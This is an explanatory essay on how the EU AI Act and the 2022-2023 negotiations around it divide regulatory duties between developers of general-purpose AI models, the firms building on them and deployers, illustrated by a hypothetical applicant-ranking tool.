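# Which Duties Should Fall on the Original Developers of General-Purpose AI Models

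## General-purpose models and the companies that build on them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The language models behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are examples. The same model can draft a letter, write software, answer a medical question or sort job applications. The company that trains it may supply it to thousands of other companies, which adapt it for their own purposes. When a product that several companies helped make in this way harms someone, lawmakers have to decide which of them should have taken precautions.

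*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Developers typically train such models on very large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict withheld parts of the data, so nobody has to label each example by hand. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

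Generality is a matter of degree. As a rough marker, the Act's preamble says that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data (quoted in Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). The older term "foundation model" means nearly the same thing. The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft from the negotiations over the Act, described foundation models as the product of algorithms meant to "optimize for generality and versatility of output".

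Legislators have mostly used training compute to single out the most powerful of these models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that computers perform while training a model. Developers know this number before they release a model, and it serves as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion. Smith and colleagues point out that compute is only one possible way to approximate the risk a model poses.

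According to *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble, the law should set general-purpose models "apart from the notion of AI systems". Lee and Chaudhry (2024), in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, explain that people can use a model only after someone adds other software or hardware, such as a box for typing questions, and that the whole assembly is the AI system. OpenAI makes both the model GPT and the system ChatGPT, but a model and a system can also come from different companies. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's model.

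The original developer is the company that trains the model and first releases it. EU law calls this company a "provider", but it uses the same word for a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so European texts are easy to misread. A downstream developer adapts someone else's model or builds a product on it. A deployer is an organisation that uses the finished product in its own work, which excludes a person using a chatbot at home for personal reasons. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides downstream developers into fine-tuners, who train an existing model on new data to suit it to a task, and integrators, who embed a model in a product and decide what the product is for. One firm can do both, and a large technology company may fill all of these roles.

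### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The firm pays for access to another company's language model and builds the tool around it. An employer with three hundred applications for one post buys the tool and interviews the ten highest-ranked applicants.

The original developer chose the training data, designed the model and built in whatever safeguards it has. It can test the model for general tendencies, such as whether its assessment of a CV changes when only the name changes. But the developer does not know what the job is or who has applied, and it may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring unless the software firm tells it or its own monitoring detects this use.

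The software firm decides which parts of a job application the model receives and writes its standing instructions, such as to score each person out of a hundred against the job description. It may also fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions. If the people who made those decisions favoured men, fine-tuning can carry that preference into the rankings. The firm can test the finished tool on sample applications, but it cannot inspect the original training data, so it depends on the original developer's documents for information about that data.

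The employer has the real applications, knows the job, and later learns how the people it hired performed. It alone decides whether a recruiter reads the low-ranked applications or the software rejects them automatically. It can see a pattern in the results if it looks for one, but it cannot trace the pattern back into the model.

Suppose the tool ranks women who have taken career breaks below men with the same qualifications. The fault might lie in the original training data, the firm's fine-tuning data, an instruction that rewards continuous experience, the employer's job description, or a combination of these. Each company has only part of the evidence needed to identify the cause.

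Teichmann proposes four principles for how the law should allocate duties in such a chain: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He argues that companies should bear more responsibility for a design or setting the more control they have over it, and should guard against harms they can reasonably foresee. For the hiring tool, these principles point to more than one company. The original developer could foresee that a model trained on human writing might treat men and women differently, but it could hardly foresee one customer's instruction about continuous experience. The software firm could, because it wrote the instruction. Only the employer controls what happens to the people at the bottom of the list. People who accept all four principles can still disagree about which company should bear the largest share of the duties.

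Real chains often include more than three companies. According to *Recital 88* of the Act, many parties supply the tools, services, components and processes that end up in an AI system. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) analyzes several configurations that he calls deliberately simple, and each of them could apply to the hiring tool.

- The software firm may reach the model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which hosts many developers' models. It then has a contract with the cloud company and possibly none with the developer of the model.
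- It may build on an intermediate product, a general assistant that a second company has made from a third company's model. The maker of the assistant may itself lack full information about the model inside.
- It may buy fine-tuning data from a specialist, and it may add a retrieval step, in which the tool looks up documents at the moment of each request and passes them to the model. Fine-tuning may happen once, while the documents can change every day.
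- It may turn the tool into an agent, a system that takes actions with some autonomy, and let it search the web for information about each applicant. The operator of the search service may have no idea that its results affect a hiring decision, and a written agreement between the two companies is hard to imagine.

Schnurr adds that when a product combines several agents, each running on its own model, the agents may interact in ways that produce behaviour no single model would show, so testing the models one by one would not reveal it. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the rules turn out. This is a reason for some care with his recommendations, but less so with his description of how firms buy and combine software.

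In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission maintains that the definitions of model and system are sufficient for agents, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually have an interface, which makes it a system. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels research organisation, is less satisfied. CERRE (2025), in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality*, argues that agents fit neatly into neither the general-purpose model category nor the high-risk system category, and that they shift much of the risk to choices that deployers make. These positions are compatible, since the definitions can cover an agent and still leave open who should monitor what it does. CERRE suggests keeping one company primarily responsible before a product reaches the market, to avoid duplicate work, and strengthening cooperation among all the companies afterwards.

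How the software firm obtains the model also matters. If the original developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can log requests, refuse some of them, correct the model for every customer at once, or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run them on their own machines and modify them. The developer cannot see what people do with the copies or recall them. Teichmann treats this loss of control as the reason the AI Act relaxes some duties for openly released models and leaves more of the burden with whoever puts them to use.

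### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people outside the field had heard of general-purpose AI. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* aimed, according to the Commission's summary, to address "risks of specific uses of AI". It sorted those uses into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

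The sorting depended on intended purpose, which the law now defines as the use for which the provider intends a system, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system could count as high-risk if it formed part of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its intended purpose appeared on a list that included biometric identification, critical infrastructure, access to education, and employment. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, govern its data, document it, make it accurate and robust, and pass a conformity assessment (a formal check against the requirements) before selling it.

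At first, this is easy to apply to the hiring tool. Its purpose is on the list, so it is high-risk. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret a provider under the proposal as essentially the last company to develop a system or integrate it into a product before someone sells or uses it. On that reading, the software firm is the provider. The employer, which the proposal called the "user", had lighter duties. It had to follow the instructions, keep records, watch for serious malfunctions and make sure that any input data it controlled was relevant.

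The underlying language model does not fit this scheme, because its developer intends it for no particular purpose that could be checked against the list. Lee and Chaudhry argue that the risk depends on the context in which someone uses the model, and that its uses range from trivial to prohibited. Assigning it a risk level anyway gives odd results. If the model counted as high-risk because some customers use it for hiring, its developer would have to meet the rules for hiring tools even for customers who use it to write birthday poems. If it counted as minimal-risk, its developer would have no duties, even if half the hiring tools in Europe ran on it.

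In practice, the proposal left the original developer with almost no duties. Nearly the only relevant text was a recital that called on third parties in the supply chain to cooperate with providers and users. The software firm, meanwhile, was responsible for the quality of a system whose most important component it had neither trained nor examined. Engler and Renda judged that firms building on other companies' models might find full compliance difficult and sometimes impossible. They attributed this to the text's assumption that each system has one provider with a simple, linear relationship to its users.

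Another provision moved the burden further from the original developer. A user that changed a system's intended purpose became its provider, and the previous provider no longer counted as one. An employer that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore have taken on all the duties for high-risk systems. Engler and Renda found a similar effect when a company hires a contractor to build an AI system for the company's own use. The contractor never puts the system on the market, so the client becomes the provider of a system it did not develop and may not fully understand. Engler and Renda warned that this could encourage developers to sell their work as a service to avoid the rules.

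Lee and Chaudhry attribute the silence about general-purpose models to their obscurity in 2021, and credit ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, with bringing them to legislators' notice. The dates support only part of this, because the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, had already published a compromise text that dealt with general-purpose AI in May 2022. ChatGPT drew much more public attention to a debate specialists were already having.

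### Duties before harm and liability after it

The law can require the companies in the chain to take precautions, for example to test the model, document the training data and tell customers about known weaknesses. A regulator can penalise a company that neglects these duties even if no applicant is harmed. Liability law applies after harm has occurred and determines who pays for it. A rejected applicant who sues over the hiring tool will often have to show what went wrong and which company caused it, which is hard when three companies each hold part of the evidence.

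Duties that apply before harm are not perfectly separate from liability after it. Some of these duties continue after release, such as monitoring a product in use or reporting serious incidents, though they still apply without anyone bringing a claim. Documents that a company had to write before release can become evidence in court, and a company that fears a lawsuit may run tests that no statute requires. A legislature could also make the original developer responsible for testing and the software firm responsible for most of the compensation. Most of the dispute between the EU and the US government has concerned duties that apply before harm.

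There have been four competing positions since 2022 on who should carry those duties. Some governments and companies argue that duties should depend on how a model is used, so for a hiring tool they would fall on the firm that sells it and the employer that relies on it. Others want the original developer to answer for its model whatever anyone builds on it, because the developer chose the training data and can sometimes correct a flaw for every customer at once. A narrower approach binds only the largest developers, which legislators identify by training compute and sometimes also by revenue. Supporters of the fourth position would keep all developers' commitments voluntary.

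## The case that duties should follow the use: Washington and industry in 2022

The Council of the EU first considered placing every duty on the company that chose the use. According to *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a briefing by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, Slovenia introduced an Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems while it chaired the Council's negotiations in the second half of 2021. Under that article, selling such a system did not by itself bring the system under the AI Act. A company became the provider if it put the system to a regulated purpose under its own name, or if it built the system into a regulated product, even without changing anything. In the hiring example, the software firm would have carried all the provider's duties and the developer of the language model none.

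France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and replaced the article. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), added Articles 4a to 4c, which placed duties on the original developer as well, with the stated aim of "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". The US government and the industry associations argued for use-based duties mainly by objecting to these three articles.

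### What Articles 4a to 4c required

The articles applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one, whether or not anybody had yet used it that way. Under Article 4a a pre-trained model counted, and a customer's later fine-tuning did not release the developer. Article 4b then listed what the developer had to do:

- manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate, robust and secure
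- check its own documentation and development process against these requirements, without an outside assessor, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years
- monitor the system after release
- cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on it and give them the information they needed for their own compliance, while protecting trade secrets "as appropriate".

The French draft included most of the duties that the provider of a finished hiring tool would have. It left out automatic logging and human oversight, which depend heavily on how someone builds and uses the finished product.

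Article 4b made the list of requirements much harder to satisfy by having the developer read "possible use" in a high-risk system wherever the high-risk rules referred to a system's intended purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal had described risk management as a repeating cycle in which the provider identifies foreseeable risks, estimates how they may arise in intended use and foreseeable misuse, revises the estimates with data it collects after release, and adopts measures to reduce the risks. The maker of a hiring tool would start this cycle from one purpose, but the developer of a language model would have had to start from hiring, exam marking, border control and every other listed high-risk use the model might serve.

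Article 4c exempted a developer from Article 4b if it explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions and did so in good faith. The exemption did not apply if the developer had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A developer that detected or heard of statistically significant misuse also had to take all necessary measures to stop it. A separate article exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether. A large developer could therefore have avoided the Article 4b duties by forbidding hiring and the other listed uses in good faith, but not if it sought customers among makers of recruitment software.

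The Czech Republic, which chaired the Council after France, softened the scheme in its draft of 23 September, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The requirements would no longer apply until the Commission adopted an implementing act, a detailed rule that national governments vote on in committee. The Commission had to do this within 18 months of the law's entry into force, and the act would adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems based on technical feasibility, among other factors. The draft also narrowed the exemption, so that a developer had to exclude all high-risk uses to qualify.

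### The US non-paper of October 2022

The US government set out its objections in a non-paper, an informal document that circulates a position without formally committing to it. The European digital-policy group Open Future made it public on 24 October in a notice titled *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Four paragraphs of the US government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) deal with general-purpose AI, while most of the document concerns other matters, such as police cooperation, technical standards and the definition of AI.

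In the first, US officials recommended separating the responsibilities and liability of the "original manufacturer" from those of the companies that later use its product to develop, train and deploy high-risk AI. The word "manufacturer" suggests a comparison with physical goods. A company that makes steel tubing is responsible for the tubing's strength, and the company that builds a wheelchair from it is responsible for the wheelchair. It would be odd to make the tubing company certify in advance every product made from its tubing.

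The officials then objected that Articles 4a and 4b imposed high-risk duties without any justification that took account of the developer's "level of control" over the eventual use. Teichmann would later apply the same principle of control to the whole chain. On this view, a rule that makes the developer manage the risk of the software firm's instruction gives the duty to a company that cannot carry it out.

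The argument about visibility applies even to a developer that is willing to help. The officials wrote that suppliers may have "limited visibility" of later uses, of the context and of other information that repeated risk assessment needs. In the hiring example, the developer can list hiring as a foreseeable use, but it cannot estimate how much harm a biased ranking would do without knowing whether a recruiter reads the low-ranked applications. To revise its estimate after release, it would need to know who applied and who got the job, information that the employer has. If the software firm's instruction turned out to be the cause, the developer would have nothing of its own to fix. The officials concluded that requiring all developers to meet the risk-management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

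The officials' last argument concerned trade secrets. They wanted Articles 4b(5) and 4c removed if the drafts compelled developers to disclose confidential business information to other companies, and clearer wording if that was not the intention. They also asked that any disclosure be compensated. This was the weakest of the four arguments, because Article 4b(5) required companies to preserve trade secrets while cooperating, and Article 4c dealt with excluded uses and contained no duty to disclose. But the phrase "as appropriate" left a conflict unsettled. The software firm might need to know how the developer had selected its training data, and the developer might regard that as its most valuable secret.

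Belgium proposed a way around this in *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA* (Council of the EU, 10 October 2022). If a developer could not share information without exposing its secrets, only the authorities would see the sensitive material. Downstream companies would rely on a summary in a public EU database and would not have to reassess the general-purpose system from scratch. This addresses the worry about competitors, but a software firm trying to trace a bias would learn little from a database entry.

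Everything the US officials wrote is compatible with some duties for developers, such as documenting a model or testing it for general tendencies. They urged the Council to "re-consider the allocation of responsibilities", and objected most strongly to applying the risk-management rules to every developer. Elsewhere in the non-paper, they asked the EU to assess each AI system individually for threats, vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and magnitude of harm. That request fits the rest of their case, because likelihood and magnitude both depend on the use. In 2025, under a different administration, Washington returned to the subject in a letter about the EU's Code of Practice.

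Two details weaken the non-paper's criticism of the drafts. It objected to burdening "all" developers without addressing the exemptions for smaller companies and for those that excluded high-risk uses. It also urged changes to Articles 4a and 4b as though the Czech chair had not yet revised them, but the Czech draft that replaced direct application with a later, adapted rule is dated a month before the non-paper became public. The objection that the duties were infeasible applied fully to the French text but less to the Czech one.

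Commercial interests were also at stake. Luca Bertuzzi noted in a Euractiv report, republished by CEPA, that the leading suppliers of general-purpose AI were large US companies such as Microsoft and IBM. The US and the EU were preparing for a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council on 5 December. These commercial interests are a reason to examine the officials' factual claims closely, but they do not make the claims false.

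### The industry letters

On 27 September, four days after the Czech draft, ten associations published a joint paper, *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (BSA, 2022). The signatories included BSA, which represents business software companies, as well as the Information Technology Industry Council, Allied for Startups and the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic. They argued that developers could not realistically assess the risks of every possible use before release. In its announcement, BSA (2022) called on the EU to reject the general-purpose AI proposals outright, arguing that they would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI.

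The associations based much of their argument on the phrase "risk-based approach". They wanted duties to match the danger of an actual use, whereas Article 4b imposed them when such a use was merely possible. BusinessEurope, a confederation of national business federations, made the same complaint about the Council's position.

BSA stated the idea most generally in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. BSA welcomed the draft's recognition that nobody can evaluate AI risk "in the abstract". On this view, a language model has no risk level of its own that a developer could measure before release. The harm from an error in ranking job applicants depends on whether a recruiter treats the list as a suggestion or software automatically rejects the bottom half. The acceptable level of error also depends on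 the use, so the developer would not know when it had done enough to reduce errors.

In November, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU proposed assigning the provider's duties to whichever company determines an AI system's intended purpose. Its *AI Act updated position* (2022) describes general-purpose tools as raw material that customers turn into AI systems by defining a use. This approach has practical advantages. A regulator can usually find out who marketed a product for hiring, and that company chose to enter a regulated business, expects to profit from it and can include compliance costs in its price.

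The chamber went further than the US government by asking the EU to return to the Commission's original proposal and impose no requirements on tools without a particular purpose. Yet elsewhere in the same position, when discussing providers and users of high-risk systems, it argued that obligations should fall on whoever can meet them at the relevant stage of an AI system's life. Extended to the original developer, that principle would assign it the duties that concern the original training data, because no other company can carry them out. In *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022), BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi likewise called for assigning obligations to the companies best placed to meet them. In an earlier paper on the Act, BSA had accepted obligations on AI development as long as they concerned processes and transparency and did not demand the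 impossible, such as error-free data.

Brookings (2022), the Washington research institute, also objected to the Council's approach because of its effect on open-source developers, who publish models for others to use freely. It warned that legal liability would discourage such work, concentrate power in large technology companies and hinder research that the public needs to understand AI. A volunteer group that publishes a model has no customer contracts and no record of requests, so it is among the developers least able to see how their models are used. The exemption for smaller companies would have covered some open-source developers, but not a large company that releases a model openly.

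### The hiring tool under a use-based rule

Under the rule that AmCham EU proposed, the software firm must find and fix the problem with career breaks, because it wrote the instruction that rewards continuous experience. It can run the tool on sample applications that differ only in a two-year gap, see the scores fall, rewrite the instruction and test again. The developer does not need to know that the tool exists, and its other customers do not pay for hiring compliance they will never use. The employer remains responsible for following the firm's instructions and for how it treats the lowest-ranked applicants. If the instruction caused the problem, this arrangement works well, and a duty on the developer would have added cost without finding the fault.

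Now suppose the model itself scores applications with career breaks lower, whatever instructions it receives. The software firm can still detect the pattern, but it cannot examine the training data and may be unable to retrain the model, so it can only compensate for the bias, switch to another model or withdraw the tool. Every other firm that builds a hiring tool on the same model will have to discover the flaw for itself.

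The first reply to the use-based view is that the downstream firm cannot see inside the model, just as the developer cannot see how it is used. The Future of Life Institute (2022) cited a policy paper by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, which warned that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act would shift the whole burden of compliance to the companies using them, and that this might be too much for a small firm, or even impossible. Mozilla (2022), the maker of the Firefox browser, rejected rules that put the key obligations on only the developer or only the downstream firm, since neither can meet them alone.

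AmCham EU answered that companies could divide the work by contract. A large bank might obtain a developer's test results that way, but a recruitment start-up that accepts standard terms online is less likely to. With a freely downloaded model, there may be nobody to negotiate with. EU law has since settled part of this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the companies that build on them, as the European Commission explains.

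ALLAI (2023) proposed a compromise under which the developer would answer only for uses it could reasonably foresee. This is closer to the Council's "possible use" than it looks, because the Council's wording covered only high-risk uses, and the Act lists most of those under eight headings, such as employment. Any developer of a language model could read that list and foresee that the model might be used in hiring. This weakens the claim that developers faced an endless number of uses to assess, but does not refute it, because a single heading covers many products, and AmCham EU complained with some justification that the list was vague.

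### Which claims depend on facts

The claim that a company should answer only for what it controls is about fairness, and evidence alone cannot settle it. Most of the rest of the case depends on factual claims that the 2022 documents do not support with measurements. The non-paper includes no example of a developer that tried to assess its model for high-risk uses and failed, and AmCham EU gave no figures for the cost. The opposing claim, that small downstream firms might be unable to comply, was also a prediction.

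How much a developer can see of its model's use depends on whether it hosts the model or releases the weights. A host can ask business customers what they are building, though it may have promised not to read their data and will rarely learn what happened to the applicants. Developers of open-weight models may be unable to follow a rule written for hosts. The US officials wrote that suppliers "may have" limited visibility, which allows for this difference.

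Whether compliance is impossible also depends on the duty. A developer can test whether a model scores the same CV differently under a man's and a woman's name without knowing anything about the employer, but would need to know a great deal to certify that a ranking is accurate for a particular job. Research on model evaluations would have to establish how many serious risks developers can test for without such knowledge, and in 2022 there was little evidence on this.

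Article 4c also raised the question of whether developers would respond by forbidding high-risk uses altogether. If most had done so, European software firms would have lost access to the best models, which is what the Future of Life Institute expected to happen if the law left developers out. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale under the final Act. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes advanced business customers who check a supplier's acceptable-use policy when they negotiate a licence, and a lawyer who expects suppliers to start competing on the uses they allow.

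The Council postponed these questions. Its general approach, the position national governments adopted in December 2022 before negotiating with the European Parliament, kept the Czech solution, as Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* reported. In its note of 25 November, the Council explained that the Commission would consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment before deciding how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have to consider technical feasibility and the chain of companies involved, and the member states would keep the final say.

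## The case that original developers should answer for their models, and the European compromise of 2023

In April 2023, four months after the Council postponed its decision, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, which urged the legislators negotiating the EU's AI Act not to exempt original developers. They came from research institutes such as the AI Now Institute, from universities, from Mozilla and from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, 57 organisations and individuals signed the brief.

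### The experts' letter of April 2023

Gebru and colleagues' central claim is that some flaws enter a model when its developer collects the data and makes the main design choices, and that these flaws carry over into every product built on the model. Language models have produced hate speech against minorities and have reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. They argue that such harms will occur however a downstream developer adapts the model, and that only changes to the model itself can address them.

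The word "only" is too strong. A software firm can block outputs that contain phone numbers, or adjust the scores of applicants with career breaks, without changing the model, though each firm has to do this for itself. The paper gives examples of harm but does not measure how much of it downstream firms could prevent, so its claim that nobody can reduce these risks effectively downstream remains unproven.

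US officials had treated the variety of uses as a reason to spare the developer, but Gebru and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if no company or regulator can imagine every use, checks on individual uses will always miss some, so somebody should look for the sources of risk before the model spreads. The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because a developer can look for medical records in its training data without knowing its customers, but it would need to know them to estimate the harm from a bad ranking.

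The experts also argued that many developers are large companies that could pay for thorough evaluations, while the firms that build on their models are scattered and often small. Most of those firms cannot obtain or interpret the training data or find out what the developer failed to test. If the law bound only the last company in the chain, a developer could sell unbranded models for others to market under their own names, and profit without answering for the products. Mehtab Khan, a co-author, gave the example of a model that imitates musicians when interviewed for *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023). Lawmakers worried about such a model would want to know where the developer got its recordings and on what licence terms, and the maker of a music app may not know.

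Gebru and colleagues especially criticized the Council's exemption for developers that excluded all high-risk uses. They compared these exclusions to online privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how companies use their data. Under the exemption, a developer could add a sentence forbidding use in recruitment and would then have little reason to examine its model for hiring bias. A software firm that built a hiring tool anyway would carry all the duties, including those for flaws it could not have prevented. This argument is persuasive for flaws in the model, since the ban does not change the training data, but it is weaker when a developer enforces its ban. The French draft had required developers to act against misuse they detected, a condition that Gebru and colleagues did not discuss.

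Their last point makes their other proposals harder to write into law. They wrote that no stable standard existed for evaluating general-purpose models, and that a fixed set of benchmarks could turn scrutiny into box-ticking. A facial recognition model, for example, may be accurate on average but much less accurate for ethnic minorities. They wanted developers to document their data and models and test for many kinds of bias, with researchers and civil society helping to choose the methods. Without a fixed standard, though, a regulator has no way to tell when a developer has done enough. BSA, on the other side of the debate, had raised the same difficulty.

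### Sharing the duties, or handing over the model

Mozilla, whose policy researcher Maximilian Gahntz later co-wrote the letter, had already tried in 2022 to divide the duties between the companies. In its example, which resembles the hiring tool, company A asks job applicants for writing samples and summarises them with company B's language model, which it accesses over the internet. A fine-tunes the model on samples from earlier applicants to improve the summaries.

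If the law makes A the only provider, A has to document data and design choices that it has never seen and that B may regard as trade secrets. B, as the only provider, would have to test the accuracy of a use it does not know about and vouch for fine-tuning data it does not hold. Mozilla therefore proposed that B meet the requirements "to the fullest extent possible", pass a conformity assessment, and give A the information it needs to meet the rest. A would test the system under realistic conditions and make sure that people oversee it. Mozilla would have exempted developers that published a model openly, outside a commercial service, and made the necessary information available. The duties would then have fallen on whoever adapted the model for a high-risk use.

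This fits the facts of the hiring example better than either extreme, but "to the fullest extent possible" leaves the division of responsibility unclear. If the rankings turn out to be biased, B can blame A's fine-tuning data and A can blame B's model. A regulator would need access to both companies to determine the cause.

Engler and Renda, in a study partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, suggested dividing the work according to a principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He argued in 1970 that the law should place responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively assess and reduce a risk. For AI, they ask separately who in the chain can most easily detect a risk and who is best placed to act on it. These can be different companies. In the career-break example, the software firm can most easily detect the pattern, but if the cause lies in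 the model, the developer is better placed to correct it. In such cases, a rule that makes a single company responsible will give one of the two tasks to the wrong company, unless the company that finds a problem can make the other one act.

Engler and Renda doubted that a software firm could do its part if it could reach the model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets the firm send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The firm cannot open up the model, and each additional test costs money because the developer charges by the amount of data. Engler and Renda proposed that the law either require developers to work with downstream firms, including after the product is on sale, or encourage developers to sell the model itself with extensive documentation. They did not want a ban on API access for high-risk uses, and they recommended a voluntary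 code for the developers' own conduct.

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) turned the second option into a requirement. A developer that wanted to sell its model for hiring, medicine, education or finance would have to hand over the trained model and documents about its data and training. The customer could then test the model without limit inside its own product, build its own measures of performance, remove parts of the model or retrain it. Because the customer could examine everything, it could bear full responsibility, and the regulator would deal with one company. Engler agreed with US officials that duties on the developer could not guarantee a safe product, since a well-made model can still perform badly in a particular use. Unlike them, he did not think developers should therefore be free to withhold information from their customers.

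The proposal has drawbacks, some of which Engler acknowledged. Developers prefer to keep their models on their own servers, where they can charge for each request and protect their intellectual property, but he thought high-risk uses too important for lawmakers to defer to that preference. He also conceded that transferring models would not prevent malicious use, such as fake pornography or harassment, and would probably make it slightly worse. As Engler and Renda explain, the trained model does not contain the training data, so the software firm could measure a bias and perhaps train it away but might not be able to trace it to its source. A recruitment start-up also may not have the staff or the computers to examine a large model, even if it owns a copy.

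### Parliament's duties for foundation models

When the letter appeared, the Council already had a position and Parliament did not. The Council planned to leave the content of the duties to a later implementing act. The advantage was that nobody yet had to write rules for a technology that few officials understood, but the law itself would not contain the most important rules. Mozilla had warned that companies with large lobbying budgets could use the later, less public stage to weaken them.

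Parliament changed its approach more than the Council did, probably in good part because of ChatGPT. In April 2022, two committees of Parliament published a draft report that, as Engler and Renda read it, left the Commission's treatment of general-purpose models almost unchanged. On 17 April 2023, twelve members called for new rules on powerful general-purpose AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who co-wrote the letter, said attention to generative AI had made the exemption more visible, according to NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*.

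On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments. Members approved them by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its summary of the bill's progress. A new Article 28b listed what the developer of a foundation model had to do before release:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove
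- use only datasets that it had put through suitable checks, including checks for bias
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity
- reduce energy use in line with standards, once these existed
- write documentation and instructions that would let downstream companies meet their own duties
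- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

Parliament argued in the recitals that downstream companies have no control over how a developer builds a foundation model, which creates an imbalance of power between them, and that the models are complex and can have unexpected effects. These arguments are close to those in the experts' letter. Parliament added that the new duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems. This avoided part of the objection to the Council's Article 4b, which had applied the high-risk requirements to any model that might be used in such a system.

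Article 28b also omitted the exemption that the letter had criticised, for developers that excluded high-risk uses. It applied whether the developer sold a model on its own, embedded it in a product, offered it as a service or released it under an open-source licence. Parliament went further than Mozilla, which had wanted to exempt non-commercial open-source releases.

Parliament also tried to solve the problem of unequal contracts, which AmCham EU had left open when it suggested that companies divide the work by agreement. A supplier and the maker of a high-risk system would have to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier would provide. An unfair term that a larger company imposed on a start-up or other small firm would not bind the small firm. A term that excluded the larger company's liability for gross negligence, for instance, would always count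 as unfair. If the two companies disagreed about whether the small firm had been able to negotiate, the larger one would have to prove that the small firm had.

A recital included Engler's idea as one of several options. A developer that offered its model through an API would have to cooperate with downstream companies for as long as it provided the service. It could avoid this by transferring the trained model with extensive information about the data, or by restricting the service so that downstream companies could comply without further help.

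Article 28b also had weaknesses. The Council's "possible use" test at least referred to a list of high-risk uses, whereas Parliament asked developers to consider risks to democracy and the environment without reference to any particular use. The words "reasonably foreseeable" limited this duty, but how much would have depended on regulators and courts. The article also set no lower limit by size or computing power, so a small company with a modest foundation model would have had the same list of duties as OpenAI. Parliament admitted that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development. It relied instead on developers' own assessments, with independent experts involved. That is hard to reconcile with requiring "appropriate levels" of interpretability, which nobody had defined.

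### "Mandatory self-regulation"

In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, the three largest EU economies intervened. France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page non-paper, opposes "un-tested norms" for foundation models and calls for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The three governments argued that the Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology, and that the risks lie in the application. The US and industry positions of 2022 were based on the same principle, which now had the support of governments with votes in the Council.

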